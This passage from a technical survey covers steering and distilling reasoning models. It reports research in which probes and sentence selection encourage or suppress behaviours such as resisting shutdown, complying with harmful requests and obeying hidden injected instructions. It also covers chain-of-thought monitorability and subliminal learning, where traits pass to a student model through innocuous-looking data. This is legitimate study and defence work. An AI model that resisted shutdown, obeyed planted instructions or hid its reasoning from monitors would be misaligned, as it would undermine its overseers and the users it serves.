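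Closed models have this problem too. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its chain of thought, such as to solve a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome", only 5% of the time. More reinforcement learning made models less compliant. The paper presents this inability as an advantage, because a model that cannot control its chain of thought will find it hard to hide misbehaviour from anyone who reads it. But it is an obstacle for a developer who wants to steer the reasoning. The same inability may be why Vitenko's request for brevity removed so few of the doubtful paragraphs.

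Training can make models more compliant but somewhat less accurate. Kwon and colleagues rewrote GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning to follow the rules and fine-tuned the model on 238 examples. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. They suspect overfitting, since the training questions came from a different source than the test questions. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) also reports that controlling the language in which a model reasons lowers its accuracy.

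Reasoning can also affect compliance in the final answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking helped with rules that need planning over the whole text, such as overall counts, but hurt with rules about exact local form, which one stray token can break. In the Qwen3 models, the two effects nearly cancelled, so the average score changed little.

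### What an answer format costs

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether asking for an answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX changes only how the answer appears or also makes it less accurate. They used mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. They also tested constrained decoding, where software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest.

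With thinking mode off, requesting the format lowered the average accuracy of six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 points. With constrained decoding added, the losses were 2.3 to 8.7 points. In matched comparisons, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Including worked examples of the format in the prompt did not remove the loss.

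This probably happens because the format leaves less room for reasoning. The structured answers were shorter than the free ones in 71% of cases, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Two remedies support this explanation. When the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy clearly improved in 42 of 72 comparisons and clearly worsened in 2. Letting the model think before it wrote the structured answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11.

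An interface that leaves no room for reasoning can lower accuracy much more. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a detailed JSON instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard MATH problems by 26 points, to 34%. When the interface forced the model to reply with a function call, the model wrote only the call's arguments, and accuracy was 10%.

Newer closed models seem to mostly avoid this problem. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average, with or without the constraint. The request alone did not reduce GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy, but forcing it to write valid XML lowered its MATH-500 accuracy by 59 points because it filled the fields with placeholders instead of calculating.

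Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, disagrees about the cause, attributing it to the decoder rather than the request. The disagreement may partly reflect differences in models and software. Scoring can matter even more. When Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K with three rules for finding the final number, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. Lee and colleagues found that such rules missed correct answers inside format markup, so they had a language model judge the MATH-500 answers, which reduced the measured loss.

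### Combining the predictions of several models

Software can also adjust a model's next-token scores, or logits, using two other models, an expert that has the desired behaviour and an anti-expert that lacks it:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{base}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{expert}} - \ell_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

$\gamma$ sets the strength. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the base model scores three tokens (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the first token has a probability of 66.5%. If the expert's scores minus the anti-expert's are (−1, 1, 0) and $\gamma = 1$, the new scores are (1, 2, 0). The first token drops to 24.5%, and the second rises to 66.5%.

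Subtracting the anti-expert cancels whatever the two helpers have in common. If both are small models with the same gaps in their knowledge, the subtraction removes most of the effect of those gaps and leaves the effect of the expert's extra training.

Zhang and colleagues used this to make Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model, reason at length. Their expert was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and their anti-expert was the same model before training on R1's outputs. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts per question, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

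| Benchmark | 32B model alone | 1.5B expert alone | 32B model with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6% | 16.2% | 22.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2% | 51.2% | 62.2% |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 44.7% | 47.5% | 55.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.3% | 36.2% | 54.1% |

Guidance raised the average from 35.0% to 42.5%. On AIME 2025, the small expert alone did almost as well as the combination, so the large model added little. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the expert alone scored 8 and 12 points below the large model, but its guidance still improved the large model by 5 and 6 points. The expert seems to have supplied a way of working through the problems, while the knowledge came from the large model.

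Ordinary training on R1's outputs works much better, when resources allow it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 60.2% on the same benchmarks, so guidance closed about 30% of the gap. Guidance also adds less to a model that already reasons at length. Guided by a small expert trained with reinforcement learning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained 1.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.9 on AIME 2025, or 4 and 7 more correct answers in 240 attempts at each.

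The method needs three models in memory, although the two helpers together have less than a tenth as many weights as the 32B model. The models must also share a vocabulary, unless their tokens are matched. With matched tokens, the same expert improved models from three other families on MATH-500 by up to 25.9 points.

### Graded obedience to an instruction

The expert can also be the base model itself with an instruction in its prompt, and the anti-expert the same model without the instruction. This is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. With $\alpha$ as the strength, the formula becomes

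$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary prompting. Lower values weaken the instruction's effect and higher values exaggerate it. Suppose the model chooses between "Next" and "Wait", and gives "Wait" a probability of 50% without an instruction to be concise and 10% with one. The probability is then 25% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.2% at $\alpha = 2$.

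The drawback is that the model has to run twice for every token. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small add-on network, or adapter, to reproduce the effect in a single run. The adapter changes hidden states, so DIAL is a form of activation steering, but it learns only from the model's own response to prompts.

During training, the software draws a request, an instruction and a random level $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 2. The model writes a response with the adapter active but without the instruction in its prompt. The formula above gives the target probabilities at each token. Training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the target distribution and the adapted model's distribution, which is the average of their KL divergences from their midpoint. No one has to write or label example answers. Training an adapter for Gemma-2-9B took about four hours on one H200 processor.

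For each token, the adapter computes a direction $u$ of length 1 and a threshold $\tau$ from the instruction, the current hidden state and the 16 preceding states. It then applies

$$h^P = h + \max(0,\; \tau - u \cdot h)\,u$$

The threshold $\tau$ depends on the level $\alpha$. If $h = (3, 4)$, $u = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 5$, the edit raises the state's component along $u$ from 3 to 5, giving (5, 4). This increases the state's length from 5 to about 6.4, and the adapter also controls how much of the added length to keep. A state whose component along $u$ had already reached the threshold would not change.

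On 100 concepts absent from training, raising the level $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 smoothly increased the score for how clearly Gemma-2-9B expressed the concept, from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. Asking the model in words to follow the instruction at a given level did not produce this kind of control. In the serving software vLLM, DIAL kept 96–99% of the original model's output speed, while running the model twice kept 41–86%.

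The adapter learned only part of what a prompt does, though. At $\alpha = 1$ its training target is the prompted model, so a perfectly trained adapter would match prompting. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, the adapter for Gemma-2-9B reached 44.4% at that level, while prompting reached 72.8% and using both reached 76.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the combination was slightly worse than the prompt alone at every level. At $\alpha = 2$ the model followed rules about particular words better, but rules about the whole response worse.

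DIAL's tests cover concepts, personas and checkable instructions, but not mathematics. High levels can make responses less coherent, so they may well reduce accuracy on long solutions.

### Finding the sentence where a decision falls

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) steer a model by choosing among sentences it has written itself, without changing its hidden states. To choose well, they need to know what behaviour each sentence is likely to lead to.

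The researchers studied six behaviours in four reasoning models. Three come from two-option questions: preferring quick rewards, seeking wealth and resisting shutdown. The other three are complying with harmful requests, obeying an extra instruction hidden in the data, and siding with a user whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. When a model answered the same prompt ten times, its behaviour varied on 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and behaviour. On those prompts, the behaviour was not yet determined when the reasoning began.

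To find the point in a response where the outcome is settled, the researchers cut each response after every sentence, had the model finish each cut version about ten times and counted how often the behaviour appeared. Small differences in wording could change that count. In one pair of responses to a harmful request, the model complied in 70% of continuations after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% after one that began "Alright, so I need to".

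This resampling is far too slow for everyday use. If a response has 50 sentences, ten responses to each of 100 prompts require 500,000 continuations. The researchers therefore used the results to train a linear probe that estimates the same probability from the hidden state at the end of a sentence. On new prompts, the probe predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64% to 91% accuracy, and its accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Its probabilities were off by about 0.1 to 0.2 on the open-ended tasks and 0.2 to 0.3 on the two-option questions.

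### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in a model's hidden states. A detection feature shows that a behaviour has already appeared in the text, while a prediction feature shows that it is likely to appear later. Steering vectors usually come from text that already contains the behaviour, so they capture detection features.

To check whether the two differ, the researchers trained a second probe only on final answers, where the behaviour is already visible. This probe was clearly worse than the first at predicting the outcome from earlier reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the chain of thought and disappeared in the answer.

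Some of this gap may exist because the second probe was not trained on any reasoning text. Still, the distinction fits Ward and colleagues' finding that the best steering vectors for backtracking came from hidden states several tokens before the backtracking began.

### Choosing among candidate sentences

Future Probe Controlled Generation uses the predictions to steer the model one sentence at a time. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence, and a probe estimates how likely the behaviour is to follow each one. The software keeps the candidate with the highest estimate to encourage the behaviour, or the lowest to suppress it. The probe is a small neural network, which predicts slightly better than the linear probe.

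Each cell in the table shows how often (in percent) the behaviour occurred when the method suppressed it, when there was no steering, and when the method encouraged it.

| Behaviour | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring quick rewards | 5 / 46 / 89 | 4 / 26 / 77 | 10 / 24 / 60 | 3 / 18 / 69 |
| Seeking wealth | 15 / 43 / 81 | 5 / 13 / 39 | 6 / 8 / 25 | 4 / 13 / 32 |
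| Resisting shutdown | 23 / 47 / 78 | 33 / 50 / 70 | 35 / 52 / 63 | 20 / 41 / 70 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 29 / 70 / 90 | 36 / 48 / 72 | 3 / 16 / 43 | 32 / 52 / 66 |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 28 / 62 / 82 | 73 / 79 / 88 | 58 / 85 / 94 | 78 / 86 / 93 |
| Siding with the user | 14 / 70 / 94 | 33 / 70 / 88 | 43 / 59 / 87 | 40 / 66 / 88 |

The method moved every behaviour in the intended direction, but rarely eliminated one. It can only choose from the model's ten candidates, so if they all lead towards obeying a hidden instruction, it has to pick one that does. This may be why suppression barely worked for hidden instructions in Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B.

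The researchers compared these results with a difference-of-means vector added at every token, and the winner depended on the model:

- In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the vector limited to strengths that spoiled fewer than 10% of answers, sentence selection gave stronger control of three behaviours. It was about equal on wealth-seeking and slightly weaker on harmful requests and siding with the user.
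- In Qwen3-14B, selection came out ahead on everything except resisting shutdown, where its effect was weaker.
- In gpt-oss-20b, the vector was stronger on three behaviours. On the other three it ruined nearly all the output, while selection still worked.
- In QwQ-32B, the vector was usually stronger, but it had no effect on resisting shutdown, which selection could control.

The vector might have done better with finer tuning. Even at the smallest strength tested, 0.5, the vector added at every token was half as long as a typical hidden state. The comparison also doesn't show how much of selection's advantage comes from predicting the future, because the vector uses detection features and acts on hidden states, while selection uses prediction features and acts on text.

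### What the quality checks miss

One of Kortukov and colleagues' two measures of output quality was the share of responses from which they could not extract an answer in the required format. Selection usually left this share at or near zero, but it reached 15% when they encouraged R1-Distill-Llama-8B to side with the user and 18% when they encouraged gpt-oss-20b to seek wealth. Both exceed the 10% limit they set for the vector.

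The second measure was perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the vector raised perplexity in 9 of 12 cases, while selection raised it in 1. This is good evidence that selection keeps the text fluent, but the researchers ran no mathematics or other reasoning benchmarks.

This method could either preserve the model's reasoning or harm it. The unsteered model might have written any of the chosen sentences anyway, so the method never forces the model into an unnatural state. But choosing one of ten candidates can make a sentence up to ten times as likely, and over dozens of sentences the model can end up with a line of reasoning it would almost never have followed. The probe also doesn't measure whether a sentence is correct, so the software will keep a candidate with an arithmetic mistake if it suppresses re-checking best.

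Selection requires generating about ten times as many tokens and scoring each candidate. The elapsed time grows much less, presumably because a processor can generate the candidates in parallel. On one A100 processor, running 100 test prompts through R1-Distill-Llama-8B took 2 to 32 hours with selection and 2 to 20 hours with the vector. Each new behaviour also needs its own resampling data, which took another 6 to 24 hours for this model. A developer can save computation by using fewer candidates, since choosing between even two sentences changed the behaviour noticeably.

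## What does training on a teacher's reasoning pass on?

Training on a teacher's reasoning passes on the teacher's habits, such as how often it re-checks a result, and sometimes traits that appear nowhere in the text. It can also lower the student's accuracy, even when every training example ends in the right answer. In the most direct comparison with steering, an 8B model trained on a steered model's reasoning wrote about a third fewer tokens without being steered itself, but it seems to have lost more accuracy than the steered model did.

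### Learning from someone else's text

In supervised fine-tuning, the student reads a teacher's trace and learns to predict each next token. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, write the loss for a question $q$ and a trace of tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_\ell$ as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \ln \pi(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})$$

averaged over the training set. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token after the question and all earlier tokens of the trace. If the student gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 2.63. The third token contributes 88% of it, so training pushes hardest on the choices that the student finds strangest. Some of those choices carry the reasoning. Others are only the teacher's notation, formatting or way of splitting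 up arithmetic, and *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) warns that copying them token by token can undermine learning and weaken other abilities.

There is also a mismatch between training and use. During training, the earlier tokens $s_{<t}$ always come from the teacher. Once training is over, the student has to continue from its own text. If it writes 45 + 78 = 113, it has reached a point that a careful teacher's traces never contain, and it has had no practice in recovering. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how such errors accumulate from step to step. (On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch by having the student write the training text.)

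Partly for this reason, the model that solves problems best is often not the best teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each set of traces. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 for some of the teachers and two of the students.

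| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-14B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2% | 45.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 40.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 51.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 52.0% | 74.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 35.2% | 54.1% |

For both students, the 4B teacher was clearly better than the 235B one.

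However, the most familiar text is not always the most useful. Yang and colleagues measured how surprising each teacher's traces were to Qwen2.5-7B by its average loss per token before training. Of the six sets, GPT-OSS-20B's traces were the most surprising, at 1.36, and produced the worst student, with 42.7% accuracy. Magistral-Small's were the least surprising, at 0.55, but its student reached only 47.6%, while Qwen3-8B's traces, at 0.65, produced the best student. They therefore divide the average rank of the teacher's tokens among the student's candidates by the tokens' average surprisal. A low ratio means that the student gave these tokens a low probability but still ranked them near the top. Across the five students, the ratio's rank correlation with accuracy after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value.

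Correct answers don't guarantee good training data. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that student models often learned more from model-written traces that all ended in wrong answers than from correct traces written by people. The model-written traces were closer to what the student would write, and many of their steps were sound. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared teachers on a shared set of tasks, using only their successful attempts as training data. Students trained on data from DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest solver, performed best, while those trained on data from Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest solver, performed worst.

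Zhu and colleagues try to keep the teacher's corrections close to what the student would write itself. The teacher takes a wrong solution by the student, keeps the part before the first error and writes several corrected continuations. Of the continuations that are correct, software keeps the one whose first eight sentences are most probable under the student's own distribution. They score only these sentences because turning away from the error is the hard part, and later tokens are easy to predict once the context is right. On five sets of mathematics problems, both of their students had a higher average accuracy with this method than with any other they compared.

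### Students of a steered model

Vitenko tested whether a model can learn a shorter style from steered traces and keep it without the steering vector. Qwen3-8B wrote four ordinary and four steered solutions to each of 6,588 MATH training questions. For the 6,268 questions with a usable correct solution of each type, Vitenko trained one copy of the model on the shortest ordinary solution and another on the shortest steered one. Since the teacher was the same model, steered only at paragraph breaks, most of the text should have been similar to what the students would already produce.

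Two more copies trained on preferences, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The student sees two solutions to one question and learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Cao and colleagues used a loss of the same form to search for a steering vector, but DPO adjusts the student's weights. Nearly all the pairs contained a short correct solution and an ordinary correct one at least 1.5 times as long. For one student the short solution was also ordinary, while for the other it was generated with steering.

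The table compares the four students with the untrained model on 1,000 MATH questions of all levels and on 400 from levels 4 and 5. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Student trained on | All levels: tokens saved | All levels: accuracy change | Hard: tokens saved | Hard: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest ordinary traces | 0.2% | −0.52 (−1.03 to −0.07) | 2.1% | −0.88 (−1.81 to 0.00) |
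| Shortest steered traces | 33.2% | −0.85 (−1.35 to −0.35) | 28.7% | −1.44 (−2.44 to −0.44) |
| Preferences, ordinary | 8.5% | −0.12 (−0.50 to +0.25) | 7.7% | −0.25 (−1.12 to +0.62) |
| Preferences, steered | 9.7% | −0.40 (−0.80 to −0.02) | 9.7% | −0.50 (−1.44 to +0.44) |

The student trained on the steered traces learned the style almost completely. Its doubtful paragraphs fell from 21.5 per solution to 1.7, and it saved about as many tokens as steering, which had saved this model 31.9% on another set of MATH questions. But it failed the 2-point margin on the hard questions. Its teacher, Qwen3-8B with the vector attached, lost only 0.02 points on the first set and 0.31 on the second, and neither interval reaches −2.

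Some of the extra loss probably comes from fine-tuning itself, or from always choosing the shortest solution, rather than from the steered text. The student trained on ordinary traces saved almost nothing and still lost 0.52 and 0.88 points, about three fifths of what the other student lost on each set. Vitenko's design cannot separate these two possible causes from steering, and a direct comparison of the two students found no clear difference in accuracy.

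The untrained model already solves 96–98% of these questions, so damage is hard to see on them. On AIME and AMC problems, the student trained on steered traces used 15.7% fewer tokens but scored 4.46 points lower. Training on steered outputs therefore has the same weakness on competition problems as steering itself.

Preference training looks better in a smaller model. When Vitenko ran the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, students trained on steered traces saved 26–33% of tokens and lost 2.3 to 3.6 points of accuracy. A student trained on preferences between its own ordinary solutions, with all its weights adjustable, saved 25.3% on MATH-500 and lost 1.0 point (interval −2.0 to 0.0). This only just met the margin, but neither steering nor the request for brevity had met it on that benchmark. Using steered solutions as the preferred ones made the saving smaller. Each student was trained only once,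 so another run could change the order of close results.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Vitenko kept traces that had correct answers and few tokens. Selecting traces by their content does not fully control what a student learns. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait from data that never mention it. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls.

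Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. Their main teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a prompt that began "You love cats." The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers removed every output that was not a plain list. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed lists with any conceivable link to cats, such as a 9 for their nine lives. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model, without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 ways, this copy answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average over six runs (interval 49.0% to 86.4%), compared with 2.0% for the model without this training.

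Their explanation starts from two differences of means:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mu_{\text{prompted}} - \mu_{\text{original}}, \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mu_{\text{trained}} - \mu_{\text{original}}$$

Each $\mu$ is an average hidden state over the same requests for numbers. The first vector measures how the cat prompt changes the model, and the second measures how training on the numbers changes it. The two vectors came to point in similar directions during training. For a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

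Similar directions could still be a by-product of the real cause, so the researchers tested whether each vector was sufficient and whether it was necessary. A vector is sufficient if adding it produces the preference without the prompt or the training, and necessary if removing it makes the preference disappear. To remove the vector from the student, they reset the hidden state's component along it to the original model's level. The table also includes a second experiment, in which they fine-tuned the teacher to prefer cats. That preference passed on more weakly, reaching 19.2% in the student.

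| Test | Teacher with a prompt | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher vector to the original model while it writes the numbers | student clearly acquires the preference | student acquires 50% of the effect |
| Remove the teacher vector while the teacher writes the numbers | nearly all of the effect disappears | preference does not pass on |
| Add the student vector to the original model | preference clearly rises | 58% of the effect appears |
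| Reset the student's component along the student vector | over 50% of the effect disappears | over 80% of the effect disappears |

The evidence is strongest for the teacher, where removing one direction stops almost all of the transfer. Much of the student's preference can remain without the vector, and Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains everything. They also chose layers and strengths separately for different tests, so the percentages depend partly on how well they tuned these settings for each test.

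Numbers can carry a vector for cats because adding the vector changes all of the model's outputs, including its choice of digits. The changes to the digits have no meaning to a reader and are particular to that model, so they remain after the filter removes the meaningful changes. When the researchers added the teacher vector at half strength to the original model, its average loss on the teacher's numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, which is 32% of the reduction from the cat prompt itself. A drop of 0.045 makes a token only about 5% more probable, but over 100 tokens it makes the whole sequence about 90 times as probable ($e^{4.5}$). Training can therefore lower the loss on the numbers by moving the student along the vector, and the student ends up with the entire vector, including the part that concerns cats.

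The researchers tested three predictions of this account. First, if the student inherits a vector, a trait should pass on only where the vector can produce it. Across 16 animals, the preference that steering could induce correlated with the preference the student acquired (0.75), and no preference passed on for the four animals where steering had zero effect. Second, vectors without meaning should also pass on, and students of models steered with random vectors learned those vectors. Third, a different model should not respond to the same quirks in the digits. When Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes were trained on the 7B teacher's numbers, their preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points.

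### What a filter cannot remove

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in code and chains of thought, so reasoning traces can carry a trait. A developer who checks every answer and reads every line of the traces could still pass on a teacher's bias to the student.

However, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this transfer happens only under narrow conditions and may be easy to prevent by accident. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, and the correction's rank limits how complex it can be. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, the share of answers naming wolves was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. In their tests of animal preferences, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. When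 they left out the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student named wolves in only 13% of its answers.

Blank and colleagues agree that full fine-tuning did not pass on the animal preferences, although it can still weakly pass on steering vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

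A student trained with LoRA on the outputs of a steered copy of itself meets the main conditions for the hidden channel. Vitenko's 8B student was trained this way, so it may have acquired something like the vector that steers against re-checking, along with that vector's side effects. No one has compared the student's hidden states with the vector. The hidden channel is unlikely to be the main route, though, because the shorter style is visible in the traces, and full fine-tuning taught it to the 1.7B model about as well as LoRA did.

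What if the developer doesn't know which trait to look for? Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for it in the changes to the weights. One teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and a copy of the same model trains on each. The task skills should vary from one copy to the next, while the teacher's trait should leave nearly the same mark on all of them. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change to the weights and $S$ the covariance matrix of the changes, they estimate the trait's direction as

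$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

Suppose four copies change by (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 6) and (1.1, 6), where the first number is the change in the trait and the second is the change in a skill. The average change, (1, 4), points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. The result is (100, 1), which points almost entirely toward the trait.

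Egan and colleagues demonstrated subliminal learning on seven new tasks and recovered the animal preferences without being told what they were. When they exaggerated the direction their method found, the model started to mention the animal in unrelated answers. When they removed it, the preference faded with almost no effect on task performance. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to check whether it represents a trait. The method would also fail for a trait that the tasks themselves require. For example, when the goal is shorter reasoning, re-checking less often may be such a trait.

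### Supplying the trait during training

If the developer does know the trait, preventative steering can keep it out of the weights without removing any data (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The method uses a persona vector, which is a difference of means for a character trait. The developer adds the vector $v$ for the *unwanted* trait, at strength $\epsilon$, while the student trains, and removes it afterward. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares the vector to a constant dose of the trait, which relieves the pressure in training to build the trait into the weights.

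As a simplified example, suppose the student starts with a component of 0 along $v$, and fitting the data requires a component of 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they contribute 3. If the vector contributes 2 during training, the weights only need to contribute 1, and that 1 remains when the vector is removed. If the vector contributes 4, training pushes the weights' contribution to −1, so removing the vector leaves the student with less of the trait than it had at the start.

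Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found much the same in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on malicious answers and had GPT-4.1-mini rate its later answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training, 33.3 after preventative steering at $\epsilon = 2$, and 2.8 after steering at $\epsilon = 9$. At $\epsilon = 2$, the vector reversed the training signal along its direction, and the trained model's hidden states had a smaller component along that direction than the original model's. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place. The reversal explains only part of the protection, because some protection remained when they removed the component of the training signal along the vector.

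The vector can also block things the student should learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and treated the capitals as a harmless skill. The student wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after ordinary training but only 50.8% after preventative steering at $\epsilon = 2$, and stronger steering reduced this share further. Preventative steering did little to reduce a tendency to make things up, whose score in this model fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

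*Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, by the group behind persona vectors, compares the method with ordinary steering after training. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts that were new to it, which also led it to make things up more often. They then made each method just strong enough to bring the rate of made-up answers back to its original level.

| | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
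|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% | – |
| Ordinary training | 93% | – |
| Steering after training | 37% | substantially lower |
| Preventative steering | 79% | preserved |

MMLU accuracy held up at every strength of preventative steering tested. It also barely changed when the method was used on harmless medical data, which contained no unwanted trait to block. The method had also largely preserved MMLU accuracy in the original experiments. A likely reason for its advantage over steering after training is that the student can adapt to the vector during training and then runs without it, whereas steering after training disturbs every answer.

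Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not write long chains of thought, so these MMLU results are weak evidence about reasoning models. The closest test on mathematics is small. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani trained Gemma 2B Instruct to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which the user proposes an answer and is always right. Such data can also teach a model to agree with wrong answers. Preventative steering against sycophancy reduced this without making the model worse at the problems. It worked better than inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted trait in the training prompts, but only when the steering vector came from prompts close to the task.

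Inoculation prompting needs no access to hidden states. Anthropic regards preventative steering as a variant of it and cites evidence that inoculation prompts can also block subliminal learning. With either method, the developer has to name the trait before training begins.

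## Can a steered or better-informed copy of a model teach it?

A copy of a model that has seen the solution can teach the original, but it also passes on habits that make sense only if you know the answer. In two papers from 2026, this kind of training lowered reasoning models' accuracy on competition problems by up to 7 points. Two other papers report gains. Steering the copy's hidden states prevented most of the loss, and a steered copy that had seen no solution raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

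### A teacher that only scores

Instead of learning from fixed traces, the student in on-policy distillation writes the text itself, and the teacher scores it. The teacher is usually a larger model, but a copy of the student can take its place if it has some advantage, such as a reference solution. One round of this on-policy self-distillation has four steps:

1. The student reads a problem $x$ and writes a response $y$ of $\ell$ tokens.
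2. The copy reads the problem, a reference solution $r$ and the student's response. It writes nothing, but at every position it computes probabilities for the next token, given the solution and what the student has written so far.
3. An optimiser adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's.
4. The updated student writes a response to the next problem.

The loss is the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

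$$L = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the copy and $\pi_S$ is the student. $D$ can be the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$, the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric.

Reinforcement learning on final answers usually gives every token of a response the same credit, while this loss gives each token its own target. Suppose the student has written 45 + 78 = 113. A copy given the correct sum, 123, could assign "Wait" a high probability at that point, and the student would learn to write it there.

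### Learning from solutions and demonstrations

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced the version with reference solutions, which they called OPSD, in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on mathematics problems from the OpenThoughts dataset. The copy's prompt shows the solution and asks the copy to write a new answer in its own way. The copy keeps the model's original weights throughout, which made training more stable.

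Most of the disagreement between copy and student turned out to concern style. In Qwen3-4B, the average divergence was 0.92 on words such as "wait" and "so" and only 0.10 on mathematical terms. To keep style from dominating, Zhao and colleagues clip the loss, which means that they cap what each vocabulary entry $v$ can add at a threshold $\tau$:

$$\sum_{v} \min\left(\pi_T(v) \ln\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)},\; \tau\right)$$

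They also had the student write responses of at most 1,024 tokens with its thinking mode off, then tested it with thinking on. After 100 updates, average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 had risen from 37.1% to 42.5% in the 1.7B model and from 61.8% to 63.4% in the 8B model, but only from 61.2% to 61.4% in the 4B model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered accuracy in all three models. Training for more than 100 updates could make performance collapse.

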